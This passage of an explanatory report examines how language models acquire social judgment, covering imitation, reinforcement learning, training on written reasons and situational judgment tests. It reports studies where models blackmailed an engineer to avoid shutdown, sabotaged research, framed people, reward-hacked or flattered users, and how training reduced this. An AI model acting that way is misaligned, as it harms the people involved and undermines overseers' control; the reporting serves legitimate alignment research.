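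Picking the most probable move works like a majority vote. Weak players often find the good move, but their blunders differ, so each blunder gets few votes. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where picking the most probable move made a large difference. Players rated near 1500 varied less in their moves, which probably explains why the third model gained nothing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally, a model that only reproduces the mixture of their moves can't beat the best of them. They found no evidence that removing errors this way produces solutions that no human expert could have found.

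The effect on advice depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose 40 percent of counselors give the employee the best advice:

- If the other 60 percent are split evenly among ten different bad suggestions, each bad suggestion has only 6 percent. A model that picks the most common advice gives the best advice every time.
- If the other 60 percent all make the same bad suggestion, the model makes that suggestion every time, although the counselors themselves would have been right 40 percent of the time.

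The average counselor is equally good in both cases. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it reinforces a mistake that most people share. Counselors attend the same courses and read the same books, so they may well share mistakes.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this and two other ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right. But the experts' errors were random, and Abreu and colleagues note that real nonexperts often share misconceptions.

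A model can do well despite shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. It learns about law mainly from lawyers and about grief mainly from people who understand grief. In the simulations, this worked well when the experts stuck closely to their own subjects. For advice on grieving employees, it is less clear who the experts are, and confident people may write the most even if they aren't experts.

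The third way is to combine knowledge that is spread across different people. One writer may know how a company's reviews affect pay, and another how bereavement affects concentration. A model that has read both could tell the manager that postponing the review might delay a raise the employee needs. This may be the most promising way for a model to give better advice than individual advisers, because few managers can consult a grief counselor and a pay specialist at once. But combining the two writers' knowledge doesn't correct either one's mistakes.

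### Copying compared with practice

With reinforcement learning, a model trains in the situations its own replies create. Several recent papers use it for social tasks, and one compares it directly with fine-tuning on examples.

*TimeHC-RL* (2025) trained models on questions about people's beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. The training questions had one or two layers of belief, and the test questions had three or four. Reinforcement learning scored 0.68 on three layers and 0.64 on four, while fine-tuning on answers scored 0.56 and 0.50. Fine-tuning on long written reasoning did not help, scoring 0.55 and 0.42. This is good evidence that practice can generalize better than copying, but only for questions with a known answer. A chatbot could answer all of these questions correctly and still say the wrong thing to the employee.

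In conversations, a developer also has to decide which replies deserve credit. According to *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains models for tasks such as persuasion and negotiation, rewarding only the result of a whole conversation takes a lot of training and often misses subtleties in how someone talks. With a single score, a tactless remark in a successful conversation can get as much credit as the reply that saved it. The paper's method therefore rewards individual replies on several dimensions.

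Developers also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), models play characters who each have a goal and a secret. They are first fine-tuned on examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, much as Patel expects imitation to provide a starting point for experience. *SocialRL* (2026) gives a reason for the second stage. A conversation has to end before it's clear whether the speakers reached their goals and stayed on good terms, and copying replies one at a time doesn't account for that. But the scores in *One Model, All Roles* come from another language model, GPT-5-Chat, so the model is still learning from a judgment when it practices.

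## Training on the reasons behind a judgment

A model that copies good replies, or practices until its replies score well, usually finds out which replies are good but not why. Very different rules can produce the same good replies. Imagine that a developer collects hundreds of conversations in which a manager asks about a grieving employee's missed work. In all of them the employee has asked for time, the manager dreads the discussion, and the expert advises waiting. At least three rules fit every example, but they disagree about new cases in which the manager is just as nervous:

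| The employee | Rule 1: spare grieving people criticism | Rule 2: do what she says she wants | Rule 3: let the manager avoid what he dreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grieving, has asked for time (all the examples) | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Grieving, has asked to be treated normally | Wait | Raise the work | Wait |
| Not grieving, wants to know where she stands | Raise the work | Raise the work | Wait |

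Letting the manager avoid what he dreads is sycophancy, and nothing in the examples counts against it. More examples of the same kind would not help. For any two rules A and B, probability theory gives

odds of A over B after the examples = odds before × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)

If both rules predict every example equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Language models don't follow this formula exactly, but it is a useful guide for developers. A developer can add examples on which the rules disagree, but this requires thinking of the wrong rules in advance, and a model's own mistakes can lead it into cases that nobody thought of. The developer can also change the odds before the model sees the examples, by training it on text that explains why the expert would wait.

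*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the second remedy by fine-tuning two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no further reason. Before this fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less, so the chats also contributed.

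The method is named after the model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. It adds a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on AI-generated documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it. The model is then fine-tuned on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

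Anthropic has used written reasons to address a more serious problem. In 2025 it reported that leading models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company reduced such behavior. They used three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average.

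The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then had a model write new responses under extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in these transcripts too, but more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

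One of the published responses written without extra instructions also gives a reason, with the assistant refusing to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The instructions also asked for openness and deference, so they may have improved the responses in other ways. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, but it does show that two sets of examples with the same choices can teach very different amounts.

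In the most efficient data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. Kutasov and colleagues call this set "difficult advice". In a transcript they picked at random, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10 percent of the network. Attackers exploit the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to name a number because it doesn't know enough about the grid. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, suggests allowing automatic measures where they are easy to reverse, and asks whether approvals could be faster. A good adviser might do much the same for the manager, whose message also leaves out the most important facts.

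| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, refusals with fuller reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on the temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

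Claude invented the users and their problems, so nobody acted on this advice. It also drafted the replies and then rewrote them to fit the relevant part of Claude's Constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, nearly as bad as with no extra training. Leaving out the rewriting of the users' messages raised it only to 2 percent. The benefit therefore came mostly from the quality of the replies, as judged by another copy of Claude that was given the constitution. In this report's terms, the model improved by learning from verdicts, without any reactions or outcomes from real people.

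However, the advice and the tests had related subjects. Claude began by reading a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and chose principles that seemed relevant to it. The transcripts differed from the tests in form and in who had to decide, but they often dealt with the same temptation to get around rules and oversight. The results show that a lesson can carry over from advising to acting, but it is less clear how far it would carry over to a different subject, such as grief.

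### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and on fiction about AIs that behave well. A large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Another collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60 to 25 percent. These figures come from the blackmail test alone, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table.

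Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The narration gave the characters' reasons and feelings, and showed them setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the psychological content mattered, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that stories can also teach a model bad conduct.

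Li and colleagues tested their method on similar temptations. Their spec explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The comparison included models that trained on examples with written reasoning but did not read the documents:

| Model | Before | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
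| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Combining the documents with the examples worked much better than using either alone. With far more examples, though, written reasoning alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B. A developer may therefore be able to supply the reasons in either the documents or the examples.

Li and colleagues also asked whether reasons work better than more detailed rules. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into many subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at stopping models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. On one model, explanations reduced this misuse from 20 to 2 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for subrules. This advantage is moderate, but the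 test may have favored subrules, because it is much easier to list in advance the ways an AI might resist being shut down than the things that might matter to a bereaved employee.

The documents may also work for a simpler reason, by telling the model what kind of character it is. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier Anthropic experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, studied documents that made claims about Claude without demonstrating any behavior. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the user wanted. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said Claude never did it. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. In a smaller model, the first set also made sycophancy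 on political questions more common, and the second made it less common. But realistic further training greatly weakened the effects and eliminated some of them.

These documents mostly described what Claude does, and half of them described it doing something wrong. A model can evidently change its behavior to fit a description without learning a good reason for it. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation. Better character and better understanding are hard to separate in their results, because the constitution describes both.

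The improvement from the constitution persisted through further reinforcement learning. A participant in *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that this training targeted only harmlessness. Training for helpfulness might have eroded the improvement, particularly if models blackmailed people because they were trying too hard to complete a task.

### When examples contradict the reasons

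*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested less favorable conditions. Its models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, roughly as one would expect from the cheese experiment.

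The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which a dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The rate fell from 90 to 13 percent, even though the model had read 190 million tokens of documents. In the opposite experiment, making 2 percent of the examples favor the charter cut profit-seeking from 92 to 46 percent.

The formula makes this less surprising. Suppose the documents make the charter nine times as likely as profit to be the dispatcher's motive, and a dispatcher with either motive acts on it 90 percent of the time. The thousands of examples in which both motives lead to the same choice leave the odds at 9 to 1. One example of choosing profit over the charter multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.9, which makes them even, and a second makes profit nine times as likely. The model had 164 such examples and none of choosing the charter over profit.

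This is a serious problem for advice, because people who rate replies sometimes prefer the flattering one. A developer could train a model on a large collection of text about honesty, then lose much of the effect by training it on a few hundred examples that rank the honest reply second. The developer might not notice. In ordinary chat, Baines and colleagues' altered model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as the unaltered one, much as Aristotle's young men could speak about first principles without conviction.

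Rules that no example demonstrated were also hard to teach. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models that had read about the charter followed the other two more often than models that had not, with adherence rising from 19 to 53 percent for one model and from 26 to 37 percent for another. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses. So models seem to need cases as well as principles, which fits what Aristotle said about people.

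Baines and colleagues usually trained only one model for each condition, and they used public methods that may be worse than developers' own. But OpenAI, which has a developer's resources, also had disappointing results in March 2026. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios about AIs behaving well, including why they rejected the alternative, with a model trained on scenarios about AIs behaving badly. The first model did better on questions close to the scenarios, but the difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests after training on math, code and reasoning. On one of those tests, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being in areas such as health and education, the model that had read about bad behavior did better, and OpenAI has no good explanation for this.

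The two companies' results may be compatible. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model never practiced good conduct in conversations, and Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without examples of such conduct. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes using a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, credits the example chats with making the traits hold up in new situations. Written reasons seem to help most when the examples agree with them or leave the matter open, and they do little to counter examples that contradict them.

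### Values or a proxy

Even a model that behaves well in every test may have learned the wrong lesson. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objects that nobody knows whether Claude has internalized ethical values or only a proxy, something that coincided with those values during training. On this view, even a better proxy could fail once models are more capable and have more options. A model could learn several proxies from the difficult advice data. The power grid reply, for example, praises the user's caution, lists considerations and recommends a meeting of the people responsible. A model might learn to do these things whenever a question sounds serious. It would then give the manager a thoughtful-sounding suggestion to consult the personnel department, even if the employee only needed someone to tell her that her job was safe.

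The post's author replies that training does not have to build values from nothing, because pretraining has already given the model a huge amount of information about what people value. Later training only has to point to that information, though the author adds that a pointer can be imperfect too. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* describes how both sides could be partly right. A model might learn a pointer to some clear idea it already has, or it might learn most of the values in its spec, with unprincipled exceptions that earn it a lot of reward.

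The cheese experiment supports the reply about pointers. The model already knew what affordability means in art or fashion, so it only needed to learn that affordability was the point. This could also explain some of the trouble with the charter, which included arbitrary rules such as breaking ties by registry rank. The model had never seen those rules, so the training had no existing concept to point to, whereas profit was a familiar motive. Kindness and honesty are familiar concepts too, so reasons based on them might carry over better. However, the same experiment taught attachment to America just as readily, so pointing works whether or not the value named in the documents is the right one.

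Training on reasons also doesn't supply missing facts. A developer can train a model to aim for kindness, but the model still has to work out whether postponing the review would be kind. Any explanation of why to wait includes a prediction about how the employee will react to the delay. If the prediction is wrong, training on the explanation will teach the model to give bad advice for an admirable reason. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar. When the data left open which feature their programs should rely on, explanations determined which one the programs used.

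### From refusing blackmail to advising a manager

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI should not blackmail an engineer, so the tests measure whether a model does what its developers already know is right when it is under pressure in an unfamiliar setting. Advising the manager is a different kind of problem, because decent people who want the best for the employee can disagree about what to do. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on advice but measured its conduct in other situations, and they do not report whether the improved model's advice left people better off.

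The blackmail scenario was also meant to provide "something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk feel real, according to a member of Anthropic's alignment team quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A vivid scenario can still be a good test, and Anthropic did not train its later models on this one, which makes their near-perfect scores more credible. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for other kinds of misconduct in the newest models from several companies and found some.

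Within these limits, the results are evidence against the view that a model can learn judgment only from its own experience. Models trained on written advice to imaginary people made better choices in situations that were not in their training, without observing any consequences. What they learned resembles the part of practical wisdom that Aristotle called good aims, together with some skill at recognizing when those aims are at stake. The tests provide little evidence about whether they learned the other part, which is knowing what will help.

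OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Its Model Spec of October 2026 groups its guidance under five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists care as one of the five, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), the company admits that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version and is exploring training methods to help them internalize it.

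In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations favor the same response, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example about a grieving employee who has asked for time would have this flaw, because all three rules in the first table recommend waiting. In a more useful example, she would ask to be treated normally while her manager hoped for an excuse to wait, and the text would explain why her wish should count for more than his nervousness.

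## Situational judgment tests and how models score on them

A developer who trains a model on examples like that one also needs a way to check what the model has learned. Psychologists' situational judgment tests look suitable. The test-taker reads about a difficult situation, usually at work, and chooses among several responses. Employers and medical schools use these tests to select people, and language models often score higher on them than people do. How much we can learn about a model's situational judgment from its scores depends on how psychologists make the tests and what the tests measure in people.

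### Writing and scoring an item

Writing a situational judgment test starts with incidents from practice. *Situational judgment test as an additional tool in a medical admission test* describes how the Medical University of Graz wrote one for its entrance test. Students who had studied for two or three years described medical situations in which someone had behaved especially well or badly, then worked out in small groups what else the person could have done. Experts picked representative situations and edited the responses, and professors and lecturers then criticized the list and added to it.

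Next, experts rate the responses, and the developer derives the answer key from their ratings. *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* describes a test for selecting doctors for specialty training, whose key came from a panel of experts who had not helped to write the items.

An item about the bereaved employee might read: "An employee's father died three weeks ago. She has since missed two deadlines, and her performance review is tomorrow. Which response is best, and which is worst?" Suppose a panel rates the responses from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

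| Response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A. Hold the review as planned and go through the missed deadlines | 2.8 |
| B. Ask her today whether she wants to go ahead and what she would like to discuss | 4.6 |
| C. Postpone the review for a month and tell her not to worry about work | 2.5 |
| D. Say nothing about the deadlines, but lower her grade because of them | 1.2 |

The key then counts B as best and D as worst. Under a common scoring rule, a test-taker gains a point for each correct pick and loses a point for each pick that is the exact opposite of the key:

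- B as best and D as worst scores 2.
- B as best and C as worst scores 1.
- C as best and B as worst scores −1.
- D as best and B as worst scores −2.

Someone who guesses at random will average zero.

The average rating of 2.8 for A could mean that most experts find it mediocre, or that half consider it honest and the other half cruel. Developers usually drop items on which experts disagree too much, because those items have no clear scoring key. This makes the test more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases that no rule settles, which are the ones that call for situational judgment.

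A developer can also derive the key from test-takers' later success, by giving the item to several hundred managers, waiting a year or two, and crediting the response that the most successful ones chose. This key draws on real results, but they are the results of whole careers. If successful managers tend to choose B, they may be more patient than others. Patience would then be a confounder, because it could lead them to choose B and also help their employees do well, whatever happens at reviews.

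The wording of the question also matters, because "What should you do?" tests knowledge and "What would you do?" tests habits. People who want a place may answer both the same way. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* reports no important differences among 2,184 medical school candidates who were randomly given one wording or the other. By contrast, *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance*, which compared 275 applicants for medical residencies with 946 residents who had nothing at stake, found lower scores for "would" and higher scores among the applicants. A language model can answer "should" from what it has read about good conduct, but its answer to "would" is a prediction about its own behavior, which researchers would have to check against what it does.

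### What the tests measure in people

In *Situational Judgment Tests* (2015), Lievens and Motowidlo report two meta-analyses, which put the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.34 and, more recently, 0.26. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone who scores above the median also performs above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

which gives 61 percent for the higher correlation and 58 percent for the lower one, compared with 50 percent for a useless test. Once an employer knows a candidate's intelligence and personality scores, the test explains only another 1 to 2 percent of the differences in performance. Researchers also adjust such correlations upward, because employers never see how rejected candidates would have performed. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel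 selection*, argue that earlier analyses adjusted too much, and that selection methods in general predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

Lievens and Motowidlo also theorize that the tests are predictive because they largely measure general knowledge about which kinds of behavior tend to work, for example that agreeable behavior usually gets better results than disagreeable behavior. In their view, people acquire this knowledge from parents, school and their own temperament before they start a job. Motowidlo uses the term "implicit trait policy" for the weight someone gives to a trait when judging responses. Agreeable people tend to give agreeableness more weight. In a study by Motowidlo and Beier, the part of the score that reflected general knowledge predicted job performance about as well as the part that reflected knowledge of the particular job.

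If this theory is right, test-takers often don't need the situation. *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, 2015) tested this by giving 436 people a commercial teamwork test with 35 items. About half saw each situation followed by four responses, and the others saw only the responses.

People got an average of 20.64 of the 35 items right with the situations and 17.67 without them. Guessing would produce 8.75, so people kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing when they could not read the situations. Removing the situation made no statistically significant difference for 25 items (71 percent) under a strict threshold, or 16 items under an ordinary one. Across three studies, the share of such items ranged from 43 to 71 percent. People with years of work experience did not benefit more from reading the situations than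 students did.

In the third study, participants thought aloud while they answered the questions without seeing the situations, and the high scorers relied on general rules about what works. The invented item above has the same weakness, since someone who saw only the four responses could guess that asking the employee is best and secretly lowering her grade is worst. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) suggest that "situational judgment test" may be the wrong name unless the tests also assess how people judge the situation itself.

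The item would be harder if the employee had written that morning, "Please do the review as usual, and please don't ask me again how I'm coping." B would then be a poor choice and A probably the best. A test-taker who always prefers to ask first would get the original item right and this one wrong. Krumm and colleagues found that situations mattered more for items like this, in which the responses follow rules specific to the circumstances, and for items about technical job knowledge. But even technical items may require less experience than expected. On ten questions from a test of pilots' judgment, pilots with an average of 16 years of flying got an average of 6.1 right, and people who had never been pilots averaged 5.3.

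### Chatbots take a teamwork test

For *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots a German test of teamwork ten times each. The test has 12 situations with four responses each and uses the scoring rule above, so scores range from −24 to 24. The key comes from 109 team development consultants, whose average age was 50. The researchers compared the chatbots' scores with those of 276 people who had taken the test when applying to become pilots.

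| Test-taker | Average score | Correlation with the experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.87 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | 0.80 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | 0.79 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | Not measured |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | 0.78 |

The last column comes from a separate task in which the chatbots rated every response from 1 to 10. Claude scored about 1.6 standard deviations above the applicants' average, and only the best applicants scored that high. ChatGPT and Gemini did no better than the applicants. The applicants were a demanding comparison, though, because they wanted the job and earlier applicants had scored higher on such tests than the general population.

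These results are from 2024, and later models may well do better. In one of the 12 situations, the five chatbots never picked the best response in 50 combined attempts, while 59 percent of applicants did. All five identified the worst response every time, so they had not simply misunderstood the question. In another situation, the chatbots picked the best response in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 26 percent of applicants. The chatbots' ratings correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.98, generally more closely than with the experts' ratings, so a user who asked a second chatbot would often have received the same mistaken answer.

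Gemini and You.com's assistant also contradicted themselves, sometimes choosing the same response as the best in one attempt and the worst in another. In a few cases, a chatbot recommended a response that it considered, on average, the least appropriate. The chatbots together gave the keyed answer 70 percent of the time and the exact opposite 1 percent of the time. Mittelstädt and colleagues conclude that a user would have to ask several times to get reliable advice. Repeated asking would help with inconsistent answers, but not with the situation that every chatbot got wrong every time.

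### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of how well people understand and manage emotions. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the original studies, many of whom were students.

| Test | Where the key comes from | Models | People |
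|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions, at work and in private life | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Understanding emotions | Theory | 78% | 60% |
| Recognizing mixed emotions | Theory and research on emotional cues | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | Theory | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | Theory | 75% | 45% |

The last of these comes closest to the manager's problem. In one item, a colleague tells you that he has lost his job and you will take over his projects. He starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five responses range from canceling the meeting and having coffee with him to telling him that the meeting is too important to miss. Each response represents a different way of handling conflict, and each way is correct in four of the 20 items, so someone who always chose the kindest response would score about 20 percent.

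This design answers part of Krumm's objection, because a test-taker can't score well by following a single general rule. The models had to use details of the situation to pick the right response, and they picked it much more often than people did. But the right response is defined by a theory about when to accommodate, compromise, compete and so on. Psychologists have written at length about such theories, and a model can learn them from text. The score shows that the models could apply the theory to new cases, but not whether the theory is right about the colleague.

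GPT-4 could also write such tests. Schlegel and colleagues had it write new situations, responses and answer keys for all five tests, and 467 people took the old and new versions. On average, people got 62 percent of the old items right and 63 percent of the new ones, but difficulty differed widely between the two versions of some tests. On the expert-keyed test, people got 69 percent right on the old version and 93 percent on the new one, so many of the new items were too easy to be useful. People who scored well on an old version also tended to score well on the new one, with a correlation of 0.46.

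### Predicting what people consider appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of social knowledge in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 places or occasions to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate 50 of these were, from 0 to 9, and then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings.

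GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. Some of this advantage came from decimals, which participants could not use, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them when its estimates were rounded to whole numbers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96 percent of the participants.

The comparison favors the models because they tried to predict the average rating, while participants gave their own opinions. A participant who dislikes gum chewing on buses but knows that most people don't mind it would look inaccurate for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. This is partly true. They also agree that future research could give models and participants the same task.

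The models' errors tended to go in the same direction. Participants rated reading in church 6.4, or fairly appropriate, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude and Gemini also estimated too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of reading hymns and prayers, while the models treated it as reading a novel. All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, perhaps because kissing is so common in fiction. They also underestimated the rating for mumbling at the movies, which is rude in most places but is a considerate way to talk during a film. These explanations are guesses, though they fit the earlier point that writers don't describe things in proportion to how often they happen.

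The correct answer in this task is, by definition, what most people think, so text full of people's opinions is close to an ideal source. But most people could be wrong about the manager's question.

### Other countries' norms

Expert keys also reflect where the experts come from. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score on their test means agreement with Western experts, and the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used come from Australia and Switzerland. A model might do well on all of these tests and still give poor advice to a manager in Algeria.

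*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used data that could test this. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios like those in the American study. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating.

All four models predicted differences between societies that were only 43 to 49 percent as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies would object more to a given behavior, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 between predicted and actual ratings. They did better with kissing and flirting than with ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior. If so, this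 is another case in which models do worse on things that seem too ordinary to write about.

Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When a prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's answers were second closest to its US estimates. A manager who doesn't mention where he works may get advice that assumes roughly American norms. The study could not show whether the models lack the relevant information or the prompts failed to bring it out.

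### Tests written for models

Some researchers have written new tests for models, partly to measure more than a single choice. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories for *SOCIALEVAL*. The model plays a main character with a goal, such as ending bullying. At each turning point it picks one of about two remarks, and its choice determines the next episode. On average, about one in seven paths through a story leads to success. Separate multiple-choice questions test whether the model recognizes which remark shows a certain ability, such as persuasion.

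The researchers tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-R1, and compared them with 20 graduate students. The best models scored only 3 to 5 percentage points below the average student on the separate questions. They scored 17 points below in English and 24 points below in Chinese at reaching the character's goal. The models tended to choose kind and cooperative remarks even when these led to failure.

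A model can therefore recognize good social skills and still choose badly when one decision leads to another. However, writers chose the stories' endings, so the endings are closer to expert opinion than to real outcomes, and the models' lower scores may partly reflect disagreement with the writers. The human baseline is also rough because each student played only 14 stories per language, and the models tested are now old.

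*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a situational judgment test with no right answers. Experts wrote 20 police scenarios, each with six reasonable responses that express different traits, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness, and a language model generated variations. The test measures which kind of response a model tends to choose, so it comes closer than a test with an answer key to measuring what the model would do. Yost and colleagues used it mainly on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, playing various police officers, and found that each character's choices were stable over repeated runs. Such a test could reveal that a model nearly always chooses the gentlest response, which a high score on a test with an answer key might hide, but it can't show whether that response is right.

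### Whether the models had seen the answers

Models are trained on much of the internet, so their training data may include the tests. Mittelstädt and colleagues chose the German teamwork test because its scoring key is available only on request, although its situations and response options are public. Three of the five chatbots they tested could search the web, but Claude, which scored highest, could not.

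The results of Schlegel and colleagues also suggest that models did not score high mainly by memorizing items. Three of the five tests have published item lists, while copyright protects the items of the two workplace tests. If models had mainly remembered answers, their lead should have been larger on the published tests, but it was 18 to 26 points on those tests and 30 points on each workplace test. This evidence is only indirect because the tests differ in other ways.

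Leaks will probably become harder to rule out as researchers publish more items and discuss them in papers. Yost and colleagues cite a study suggesting that models may already recognize well-known personality questionnaires. Organizations that test people face a similar problem. The test for specialty training had five parallel versions because candidates took it over two weeks. Researchers could write parallel versions for models by changing one fact in each situation, as in the second version of the employee item, so that a remembered answer would be wrong. They could also remove the situation, as Krumm and colleagues did, and see how well a model still scores.

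### What agreement with experts is worth

Even without leaks, a high score on an expert-keyed test shows that a model's choices match the experts' verdicts. Verdicts on behavior are among the most common things in text. Management textbooks, advice columns, etiquette guides and forum comments all give opinions on how people should have behaved, and many of them apply the same general rules that let Krumm's participants answer without seeing the situation. It is unsurprising that a model trained on such text can predict what a panel of consultants will say.

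One could reply that the consultants' opinions reflect what they learned from experience. The 109 consultants had worked in team development for almost 16 years on average, and had presumably watched many teams recover or fail. Averaging their ratings removes individual quirks, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. The studies of job performance also support this reply, because scores based only on professional taste should not predict how well people do their jobs.

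The reply is partly right, but it is hard to say how much a key reflects experience. Studies usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may share the consultants' tastes. Experts can also be good at reading immediate reactions but bad at predicting what happens months later. If Lievens and Motowidlo are right, much of what the tests measure comes from upbringing and schooling, so a model could match the key without learning much of what the consultants learned from their work.

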